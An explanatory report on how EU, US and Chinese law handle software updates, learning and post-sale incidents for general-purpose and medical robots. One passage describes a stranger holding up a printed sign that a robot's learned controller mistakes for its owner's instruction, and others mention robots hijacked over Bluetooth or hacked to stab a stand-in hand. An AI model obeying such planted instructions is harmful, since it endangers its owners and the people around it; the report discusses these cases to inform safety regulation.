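In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the MDR and the separate regulation on laboratory tests (*Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, 2025). The Commission expected the changes to save 3.3 billion euros a year, including 2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025).

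The best-known change is that certificates would no longer expire after five years. Instead, the notified body would carry out periodic reviews in proportion to the risk class, and could still set an end date if it had good grounds, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the proposal. The five-year limit is a weak safeguard for a robot with monthly updates, but it does set a date by which a notified body must consider all the accumulated changes together. Periodic reviews could do this better if they were more frequent and covered the controller's current behaviour. If they only checked paperwork, the hospital would lose some protection.

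Notified bodies would also assess the documentation of only one representative device from each category or group in the medium-risk classes, IIa and IIb, and could audit makers remotely. Sampling suits robots badly, because two models with the same arms may run on different controllers, and the documentation for one reveals little about the other. It is reasonable for a maker of twenty similar hoists.

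The Commission wants software classes to follow clinical risk more closely. A&O Shearman expects this could put significantly more software in class I, where no notified body is involved. The robot's own controller would probably not benefit, because software that drives a device takes that device's class. The change matters more for separate programs, such as one that analyses the robot's camera images for signs of illness. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, said the Commission had also included a way for notified bodies to accept planned software changes, similar to the American predetermined change control plan (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*).

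The MDR exempts devices that a hospital makes or modifies for its own use from much of the normal procedure, under certain conditions. The proposal would make these conditions more flexible, for example by letting one hospital pass such a device to another in justified cases. The exemption makes sense for a custom splint, but a hospital that trained its robots to lift patients in a new way might also try to use it, and those robots would then run a learned controller that no notified body had reviewed.

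The reform is advancing in both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the Commission's version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The two institutions then have to agree on one text. The Commission originally expected the new rules to apply by the second quarter of 2027, which now looks optimistic.

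Open-ended certificates may not survive in their original form. The drug makers' association Pharma Deutschland complains in *MDR-Reform* that the Council's text keeps a duty to recertify. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports open-ended certificates, saying they keep patient safety high while cutting red tape.

TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, objects that patients would get fewer independent checks. It would rather reduce testing and fees for makers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. Several member states, which have no such stake, were also wary in June of the cumulative effect of so many simplifications, according to the Council of the EU. That concern applies well to robots because a medium-risk robot could benefit from several relaxations at once, even though each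 is defensible alone.

### One indication at a time

Device approval is attractive for general-purpose robots because it is the only regime covered so far that requires the maker to weigh benefits to patients against risks, using clinical data. Unlike a force measurement, a clinical study can show whether a frail person is better off being helped by the robot than by a nurse.

Medical device approval does not always require clinical test data. Only 19 of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found (39 per cent) had such data, because the 510(k) route often lets makers rely on laboratory comparisons. Among the more autonomous robots, at levels 2 and 3, six of seven had it. In Europe, a chair skill in class I would need a clinical evaluation, but nobody outside the company would have to read it before sale.

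The main objection is that authorities approve a device for stated indications, meaning particular uses in particular patients, while a general-purpose robot keeps gaining new uses. If a robot had 20 skills that involve patients and each needed six months of study, testing them one after another would take ten years, and the hardware would be obsolete by then.

Regulators can evidently cope with versatile surgical robots that gain uses over time. Lee and colleagues found that 73 per cent of surgical robots served a variety of procedures across specialties, and that 15 had first reached the market before 2015 and later obtained further clearances for expanded capabilities. But most of these robots are versatile because the surgeon is. The three at level 3, which do more of the work themselves, are each limited to one kind of job: milling bone for knee and hip surgery, prostate biopsy, or hair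 transplants. Three robots are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because someone has to test each skill that the machine itself supplies.

Broader indications could shorten the list. The maker might seek approval for helping adults sit down and stand up if they can support half their own weight. One study could then cover armchairs, beds and toilets, but it would have to include enough of each, and the robot would have to recognise patients outside the approved group. Lifting patients who cannot stand at all would remain a separate indication, because the robot would carry their full weight and they could do nothing to save themselves.

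Broader indications do not keep approved software up to date. Clinical evidence applies only to the software version used in the study, so the maker has to freeze the controller until the study ends. If the study and the review take six months each, and home robots are updated monthly, the approved version will be 12 updates behind them when hospitals can first use it.

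## When a software update requires a new approval

The hospital's approved software falls behind the home version because regulators approve a device in a particular form, and the maker cannot always change it without consulting them again. Whether an update needs a new approval depends on which law covers the robot. Under machinery law, a maker can sometimes make a large change without a new approval if it planned the change before sale, while the FDA may require a new application for a much smaller change.

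### The legal tests

Under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The European Union sets four conditions, and a change must meet all of them:

1. Someone changes the machine, by physical or digital means, after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
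4. The change requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Because of the last condition, some dangerous changes do not count as substantial modifications. Suppose an unplanned update teaches the example robot to hand out pills. Giving someone the wrong pill is a new hazard, but no guard would prevent it and the robot is as stable as before. On a literal reading, the update is not a substantial modification. An update that teaches the robot to help a person out of a chair is more likely to qualify, because a patient's pull can tip the robot and extra stability measures are therefore needed.

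If no learned software performs a safety function, the maker only has to repeat its own assessment, without outside review. The test matters only for robots already sold. Robots sold after the update must meet the safety requirements with their new software, so the maker has to revise their risk assessment anyway.

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" differently from machinery law. A change to a high-risk system qualifies if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose, even if it creates no new danger. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. This test no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. It is also not among the duties that the Commission must copy into machinery law, so machinery will probably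 keep its own, narrower test.

The MDR has no single equivalent test. The term "significant change" comes from its transitional rules for devices certified under older law, and Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that official guidance on the term covers only those devices. For newer devices, the procedure depends on the certificate. If a notified body has certified the individual design, the maker needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most medium-risk devices, the maker must report substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The maker of a class I device usually decides alone.

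In the United States, a maker needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The same test applies to devices that entered the market through De Novo. A change that significantly improves safety can also require a new clearance. The maker decides whether a change meets the test and keeps a record of the decision. If it decides not to apply, the FDA may not find out until it inspects the company.

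China's device regulator uses a more measurable threshold. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm as major, so the maker has to submit it for review. Retraining on new data is major only if the new version's performance differs statistically significantly from that of the last registered version. Comparing each update with the registered version keeps many small changes from adding up unnoticed, but a significance test can miss rare failures. If the old controller drops a patient once in 1,000 lifts and the new one twice, a trial needs about 23,500 lifts with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 300 lifts a day, testing each version would take about 78 days.

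### What counts as foreseen

Under the second condition in machinery law, even a large change can be permitted. If the maker recorded before launch that the example robot would later help people out of chairs, the update that adds this ability is not a substantial modification, even though it creates new hazards and needs new stability measures.

This is reasonable if the maker also assessed the skill before launch, as recital 32 of the Machinery Regulation recommends for planned updates. But the definition requires only that the maker foresaw or planned the change, so on a literal reading, one line in a product roadmap might be enough to meet it.

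It is also unclear when the maker must have planned the update. Recital 32 refers to updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market, which suggests that the plan must exist by then. If any plan made before the update's release were enough, a maker's own updates could never be substantial modifications, because makers always plan updates before releasing them. The rule would then cover only changes by other people. But requiring the plan earlier also has an odd result. If the maker adds the chair skill to its plans in June, a robot sold in May needs a new assessment after the update, while an identical robot sold in July does not.

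The AI Act largely avoids these problems by using the initial conformity assessment to determine whether a change was foreseen. But CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a "strategic choice" for makers, who can define the scope of that assessment broadly or narrowly. A broad assessment costs more before launch but covers more later changes. With a narrow one, a customer who adapts the system may have to reassess it. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members such as Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper.

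Machinery law could let makers avoid a new approval by planning for a broad range of updates without assessing their risks. Authorities can prevent this by treating a change as foreseen only if the original risk assessment covered its hazards. That reading fits the purpose of recital 32, but no court has confirmed it.

### Approval in advance in the United States

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker obtain approval for later changes together with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024 and applies to 510(k), De Novo and premarket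 approval. A plan has three parts:

| Part | Content | Example for the chair skill |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker wants to make | Retrain the controller to react sooner when a patient leans sideways |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | No drops in 9,000 lifts of a weighted dummy, and no increase in the maximum pull |
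| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | A faster reaction may steady patients, but may also pull someone who is only shifting in her seat |

Ten test robots, each lifting a dummy 30 times a day, would complete 9,000 lifts in a month. If there were no drops, the maker could be 95 per cent confident that the new version drops fewer than one dummy in 3,000 lifts. A maker that updates monthly cannot demonstrate a much lower drop rate without a larger test fleet, so the FDA would have to decide whether this rate is low enough for frail patients.

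*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how an update plan worked for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised the plan together with the original device. The retrained model had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, which measure how well the software recognises people with and without the disease. The company made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training set and the test set. It also checked that performance in each subgroup was no worse than the previous version's by more than an accepted margin.

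Fixed overall targets prevent a slow decline in overall performance, but results for a subgroup may still decline if they are compared only with the previous version's. If each update could be up to two percentage points worse for people over 80 and still pass, performance for that group could fall by 20 points after ten updates. A plan for the chair skill should therefore also compare every version with the one originally approved.

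Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of these (5.4 per cent) had a plan. The public record listed the permitted modifications for 90 per cent of the plans, so for about one in ten a hospital cannot find out from that record what the maker may change. The record described the protocol for 83 per cent of the plans and the impact assessment for 72 per cent.

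The modifications the FDA considers suitable are modest. They include retraining to improve measured performance, accepting data from new equipment, and limited changes in use, such as tuning the device for one group of patients. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. A plan could cover updating the chair skill after approval, but not adding it to a robot that the FDA had cleared only for steadying patients as they walk.

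### Planned changes in the European Union

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's definition of substantial modification also exempts planned updates to systems that do not learn in use, so a controller that stays fixed between scheduled retrainings can qualify.

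Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Under the exception, the example robot could learn to pull more gently on a patient with a sore shoulder, because that changes how it performs an existing function. The exception does not seem to cover learning a new function, such as carrying patients.

The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. "The controller will improve with experience" is too vague, and a list of exact parameter values would defeat the purpose of learning. Until standards arrive, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. Almost any worthwhile retraining would do that, so their view makes a good plan nearly essential.

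The MDR does not yet provide for formal change control plans, but the reform proposal of December 2025 would introduce them. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but warn that such plans have had limits in the United States, because their flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. In Europe, a maker would negotiate its plan with a notified body instead of a single national agency, and two notified bodies could accept very different plans for similar robots.

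Recital 32 of the Machinery Regulation gives makers more freedom than any of these arrangements. It sets no test protocol or pass marks, and usually nobody outside the company approves the plan.

### Three updates, four tests

The table applies each test to three updates. The last three rows assume that the maker already sells the robot as a medical device for steadying patients as they walk, in a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body.

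| Law | Security patch | Retrained controller, same skills | Skill of helping a person stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | No new assessment | Only if unplanned, riskier, and in need of new protective devices or stability measures | Only if the maker did not plan it before sale |
| AI Act | No, unless it affects compliance, as a new operating system might | Yes if it affects compliance and the initial assessment did not cover it | Yes, unless the initial assessment covered it |
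| MDR | Normally no | Depends on the certificate and the effect on safety and performance | Yes, with clinical evidence for the new purpose |
| FDA | No, if it only strengthens security | Yes if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | Yes, because the intended use changes |

For a household robot with no medical purpose, only the machinery row applies at first. If the maker then releases the chair skill with a claim that it helps disabled people, the robot needs its first approval as a medical device, so the tests for changes to an approved device do not apply.

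The middle column is the hardest to apply. A maker cannot tell from the size of a retraining how much the robot's behaviour will change, so it has to run the tests before it knows whether it needs permission. It also has a reason to interpret borderline results in its own favour, because a new application would delay the release.

Some changes fall outside all four tests because nobody has modified the robot. Suppose a robot uses a fall-risk score from the hospital's computer system to decide whom to help. If that system's supplier recalibrates the score, the robot may start helping weaker patients even though its own software hasn't changed. CERRE describes a similar problem in a chain of four hospital AI systems, where an update to one follows its approved plan but gives the others inputs outside the range their makers tested. Contracts can help by requiring suppliers to announce such changes.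 The robot's maker could also program the robot to reject scores from any version the maker hasn't tested.

The same problem arises when the robot's controller relies on another company's AI model running on remote servers. Khan and Saeed work through a case in which a supplier retrains the model underlying a medical triage system. They recommend having a documented way to return to the last validated version. This works only if the supplier still offers that version, so the robot's maker should secure access to it before launch.

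### When each robot learns for itself

If 1,000 robots adjust their own controllers every night, they produce 365,000 versions in a year, and no examiner can test each of them.

Laws differ widely on whether a robot may keep learning while in use. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act permits this within limits set in advance. In the United States, a maker's plan for changes to a medical device can include automatic changes and changes that differ from one device to another, if the FDA accepts the method for controlling them. China does not allow medical devices to learn in use. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, the MDR has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring self-learning algorithms, which may lead makers to freeze their models. Under machinery law, learning that the maker designed into the robot is foreseen and therefore not a substantial modification, though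 the limits on self-evolving behaviour still apply.

Learning on the device is easiest to approve when the robot can change only a few settings. If it may adjust its grip between 5 and 20 newtons, an examiner can test both ends of the range and some points in between. With ten such settings, testing all 1,024 combinations of extremes is a lot of work but feasible in simulation. A controller with a million adjustable parameters has far too many combinations to test. Testing the extremes also misses dangers that appear only in the middle of a range, such as a grip just firm enough to lift a glass but too weak to carry it to the table.

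Another option is to have each robot test itself before it uses what it has learned. The robot runs its new settings through a fixed set of simulated hazards and returns to the factory version if it fails any. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for medical AI, calls for a formal check of this kind to determine whether an update stays within the scope approved in advance. An examiner would then certify the check instead of every version. The check has to run on software that the robot cannot alter, and it detects only the hazards in its tests.

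Owners and hospitals can also teach robots. Under the Machinery Regulation, a business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so a hospital that taught its robots to carry patients might have to assess and declare their conformity itself. The AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. A private owner who modifies a robot for her own use is exempt under machinery law. She doesn't have to write a technical file, but nobody has to assess what she has taught the robot unless the manufacturer foresaw it.

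For now, it is safer for makers to collect what their robots learn and release it as a tested update, as 1X appears to do with NEO. This lets the maker test one version thoroughly, but the robots learn more slowly and data from people's homes goes to the maker.

### Security patches and frozen software

Engineers have often kept a certificate valid by not changing the certified software. Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands argues that makers can no longer do this, because new security threats require regular patches. His company sells test suites for compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But he is right that a patch can have side effects. A new compiler or software library may change the results of calculations or the order in which a program does things, even if the robot's own code is unchanged.

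The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will prohibit makers of most connected products from freezing their software. Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The maker of a robot expected to last ten years could therefore have to issue patches for all ten.

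The Act requires makers to separate security updates from new functions where technically feasible, which reduces the conflict with safety certification. The owner of the example robot could then install a patch without receiving the chair skill. The separation also helps examiners, because a patch that changes neither the controller nor the safety monitor invalidates little of the earlier evidence.

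Security patches are difficult to separate from changes in behaviour when the weakness is in the learned controller. A stranger might hold up a printed sign that the robot mistakes for an instruction from its owner. If the maker can fix this only by retraining the controller, the security patch is also a change in behaviour, and the maker has to treat it like any other retraining. A temporary fix outside the controller, such as making the robot ignore all written instructions, could protect owners while the maker tests the new version.

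Medical devices covered by the MDR are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act. The MDR has its own security requirements but no fixed minimum support period. If the maker sells the hospital's ten robots as medical devices, they could therefore have a weaker guarantee of long-term patches than identical robots in people's homes. The hospital can close this gap by writing a support period into the purchase contract.

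Since July 2026, high-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Few robots will benefit, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical robots and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements do not apply directly to machinery.

### The advantage of an unchanged design

The AI Act gives makers of medical robots a reason to avoid changes, because designs on the market before 2 August 2028 stay exempt from its high-risk duties until they change significantly. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council clarified that this exemption covers the type and model, not just the units already sold. A maker that lawfully sells one robot before the deadline can therefore keep selling others of the same design without meeting those duties.

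A maker could therefore sell one chair-skill robot in July 2028 and still be selling the same design in 2035 without having to show that its training data included people with one weak leg. If the maker later discovered that the data left these people out, it could lose the exemption by retraining the controller to fix the problem, but would keep it if it did nothing.

There are good reasons for some transition period. Without one, a hospital might be unable to replace a broken robot with the model its staff know, and notified bodies would face a rush of applications before the deadline. But the exemption has no end date except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. These could include robots for a public hospital, if the hospital counts as a public authority.

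A recital in the original AI Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification. Whether a modification is substantial depends on what the maker foresaw in the initial conformity assessment, but a robot sold before August 2028 will not have had one under the AI Act. The maker and the authorities would have to use its medical device assessment as the baseline, although that assessment may contain little about training data. For a robot retrained monthly, the exemption could end within weeks or last for years, depending on how they apply that baseline.

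The exemption covers duties under the AI Act itself. Household robots that count as machinery will get their AI requirements from the Commission's delegated acts, which will need their own transitional rule.

### How carmakers get updates approved

Cars already have a working system for regulating software updates. UN Regulation 156 has applied in the European Union to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The approval authority first examines the carmaker's process for managing updates and issues a certificate for it that lasts at most three years.

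For each update, the carmaker has to identify the affected systems, check whether the update adds or alters functions, and record whether it changes anything relevant to the vehicle's approval. A change to the entertainment screen normally needs no new approval. But if an update affects the approved performance of the brakes, the carmaker has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one before releasing the update.

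In cars, software that matters for an approval carries an identification number, which changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the records. The carmaker must tell owners what an update does and make sure a failed installation leaves the car with its previous software or in a safe state.

Much of this would suit robots. The example robot could carry one number for its safety monitor, another for its balance software and a third for the chair skill. The hospital could then check that all ten robots run the approved versions. A new towel-folding routine would not change these numbers. Before releasing an update, the maker would also have to decide what it affects, using a process that an authority has examined.

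The comparison is weaker for the learned controller. Regulators have detailed performance tests for brakes and steering, so a carmaker knows what an update must not make worse. There is no agreed test for a robot that helps someone out of a chair. And if one learned controller handles both the towels and the chair, the maker cannot in good faith give each skill its own number, because retraining for one may alter the other. The number and the evidence behind it would have to change with every retraining.

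### Can a plan cover what a general-purpose model will learn?

Freyer and colleagues object that change control plans work only for changes the maker can anticipate, while many advanced AI systems adapt in open-ended ways. Their comment concerns medical AI in general, but the objection is particularly strong for general-purpose robots. A maker that trains a large model on thousands of hours of household video can't list everything the model will be able to do. The model might learn to open childproof bottles because some of the videos showed people opening them.

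*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, is more optimistic. It recommends plans for moderate- and high-risk surgical technology and calls them efficient "without compromising patient safety oversight". That is a reasonable hope, but how well a plan protects patients depends on how good its tests are.

The best answer to the objection is that a plan can set limits on what the robot may do and tests that every version must pass, without predicting what the model will learn. Even if the model has learned to open childproof bottles, separate software can block that task until someone has assessed it. As with a whitelist, this works only if the robot recognises the forbidden task.

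The tests can also cover more than the skills the maker meant to improve. In Chang and colleagues' simulated tests, further training on harmless demonstrations made robot controllers more dangerous. Such an update could have passed a plan that measured only task success, but repeating the hazard tests would have stopped it.

Such testing is practical for single skills. If robots attempted each of 41 skills 300 times without a failure, that would show a failure rate below 1 per cent per skill. At two minutes per attempt, ten robots could finish in 41 hours. Testing all 820 pairs of skills this way would take them 34 days, slightly longer than the time between updates. A 1 per cent failure rate may be acceptable for folding towels, but not for holding up a patient.

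Plans are therefore a good way to approve retraining that keeps the same tasks, users and physical limits, but a poor way to approve a new kind of contact with people, because the maker does not yet have the evidence to set pass marks. Freyer and colleagues recommend that European authorities define the evidence, monitoring and triggers for reassessment when a change falls outside an agreed plan. For the example robot, the triggers could include a higher force limit, a new group of patients, or any task in which a person relies on the robot to keep them upright.

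## Monitoring, incident reports and liability after sale

A trigger for reassessment works only if someone notices when it occurs. Once the example robot is in a thousand homes, most new evidence about its safety comes from use rather than tests. Post-market monitoring is the maker's duty to collect that evidence and act on it. How much of the evidence reaches an authority depends on which law covers the robot, and the laws differ most in how they treat near misses.

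### What makers must report

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the maker of a high-risk AI system must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI, such as hospital software that sends the robot predictions of which patients are likely to fall. The maker designs its own monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council dropped a proposed binding template in 2026, and the Commission must publish a voluntary one by September 2027. The MDR requires similar monitoring for every medical device, and the maker of a robot covered by both laws can use a single monitoring system for both.

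The maker must also report some events to an authority within days. Suppose the robot, while using the chair skill, lets go too early and the person drops back into the seat unhurt. The last column of the table shows whether the maker would have to report this near miss if the rules in that row covered the robot.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near miss with the chair skill |
|---|---|---|---|
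| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption | No |
| MDR | An incident led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
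| FDA device reporting | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Yes |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | An accident with a consumer product causes death or serious effects on health | Without undue delay | No |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Information suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours | Yes, if it points to such a defect or risk |

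The two European rules that require reports only after actual harm don't cover near misses at home. Machinery law partly fills this gap, because a maker that concludes its robot is dangerous must tell the authorities immediately. But a maker could easily dismiss a single incident, such as a person dropping back into a chair, as bad luck and not reach that conclusion.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will directly produce few reports of injuries caused by robots. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law, because the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already covers injuries. A household robot with a hand-coded safety monitor is not high-risk, so neither Article 73 nor its planned equivalent in machinery law will apply to it.

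DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised them. It is unclear, for example, whether a broken wrist that heals in six weeks counts as "serious harm". The Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025 but does not appear to have finalised it.

Makers depend on users to report incidents. American hospitals must report device-related deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Under the MDR, member states need only encourage reports from health professionals and patients, although national law may require them. In a home, the owner is usually the only person who could report an incident, and she may not know that anyone wants a report.

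### Who can order a recall or a rollback

National market surveillance authorities can order recalls under the AI Act, machinery law and the General Product Safety Regulation, and national device authorities can do so under the MDR. An authority that receives an incident report under Article 73 of the AI Act has seven days to take appropriate measures. The FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can also order recalls, but the FDA must first find a reasonable probability of serious harm, and the Commission normally has to hold a hearing. Nearly all American recalls are voluntary.

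None of these laws treats a software rollback, which returns robots to an earlier version, as a separate remedy. A maker can use one to carry out an order for corrective action. It is much faster than a physical recall because the maker can change a thousand robots overnight without collecting them.

A rollback has its own risks. The old version may lack a security patch, and an owner who relies on the chair skill may be unable to get up from her armchair without it. A rollback can also destroy evidence. Article 73 prohibits a maker from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later efforts to find the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. The maker should therefore save the controller's parameters and the sensor data from the accident before changing anything.

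Monthly updates also make it easy to correct a dangerous fault without telling anyone. The FDA's definition of a recall includes corrections made on site, so an update that removes a violation affecting safety can be a recall even though no robot leaves the ward. A maker must normally report, within ten working days, any correction intended to reduce a risk to health. If the release note says only "improved stability", the hospital and the FDA are unlikely to notice that the maker should have filed a report.

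### What the records show

Surgical robots have the longest record of incident reports. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as broken pieces of instruments falling into patients. From 2007, reported deaths and injuries held fairly steady at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

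That figure does not measure how often robots hurt people, because some of the reports concern surgeons' mistakes or complications that might have occurred without a robot, and many events never reach the database. In 1986, an investigation by the US Congress's audit office found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of device problems in hospitals. The law now requires hospitals to report, so that estimate is out of date, but nobody has a reliable modern one for robots.

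Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices often come soon after authorisation. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and his co-authors examined 950 such devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* (2025). Sixty of them (6 per cent) accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most involved wrong diagnoses or measurements. The early recalls suggest that faults got past the FDA's review, but also that makers found them fairly quickly. Most AI-enabled devices analyse images or signals, so a user can sometimes catch an error by comparing the result with the original. If a robot lets a patient fall, nobody has a similar chance to check for the error before it does harm.

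For household and humanoid robots there is no comparable database, only scattered cases:

- **A kicked child.** Engineers said that the humanoid that kicked a child at a public demonstration in June 2026 was functioning "as intended", according to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*.
- **A disputed warning.** In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company. He alleged that it had dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a skull, and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.
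- **A flaw that can spread.** In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a weakness in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. An attacker nearby could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range.
- **Exposed cameras.** In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum had gained access to roughly 7,000 others, including live camera images.
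- **A hacked humanoid.** Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reported a security test in which a hacked robot stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. The finding was presented at IROS 2026, a robotics conference.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody publishes injuries per hour of use. They came to light through a video, a lawsuit, researchers and a curious owner, not through official incident reports. The kick shows why a reporting rule should not depend on a malfunction. If the kick left only a bruise, it would also be too minor to require an accident report under the General Product Safety Regulation, even though the same movement might badly injure a smaller child.

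The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a separate reporting rule for security flaws. Since September 2026, makers of most connected products have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. They don't have to report a flaw under this rule if only researchers have exploited it. Cybersecurity was also among the less studied topics in Sárosi's review.

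### Liability for an update

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software as a product. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start date one day earlier, so the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into national law.

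Suppose the owner of an example robot bought in 2027 installs the chair update. The robot lets go as she stands up, and she breaks her hip. She has to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the injury.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and whether the product can keep learning or gain new features after sale. A maker that designs a robot to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The warning "may release without notice" would not make the robot safe, and a valid certificate would not be a defence. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

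Under the 1985 directive, the maker could have argued that the robot was sound when it left the factory. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. The maker keeps that control as long as it can send updates. But if the owner ignored an update that would have prevented the accident, the court may reduce or refuse her compensation.

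The maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available while the robot was under the maker's control. Some countries may exclude this defence. The defence would be weak if the chair skill became dangerous after routine retraining, because Chang and colleagues have already published evidence that harmless training data can make a controller more dangerous.

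Proving that a learned controller caused the fall would be hard for her without help, so the directive makes it easier in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. A missing log that the law required counts as breaking such a rule.
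- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its role in her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the controller works.

The maker may rebut any of these presumptions. Through disclosure, the owner can get records that only the authorities can demand under machinery law. She should ask early, because she has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, but the maker has to keep the robot's safety decision log for only a year, if the robot needs one at all.

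For products with especially high safety expectations, a court may treat one unit as defective because another from the same production series was. If every robot running the same software version has a fault that makes it drop people, this could leave later victims with much less to prove. It would help less if each robot had been learning separately, since a defect in one controller would be weak evidence of a defect in another.

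### How long the maker stays liable

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the robot goes on the market. Ordinary updates do not restart this period. If an update in month 118 causes the robot to drop its owner that same day, the owner has about two months to start proceedings instead of the usual three years.

A substantial modification does start a new ten-year period, and the directive uses the definition in product safety law where there is one. Under the machinery rule on planned changes, the update that adds the chair skill is not a substantial modification if the maker planned it before sale, so the old period continues. If the maker did not plan it, the robot may legally become a new product on the day of the update. Continuous learning could have the same effect, but if a controller changes a little every night, it would be hard to say on which day the robot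 became a new product.

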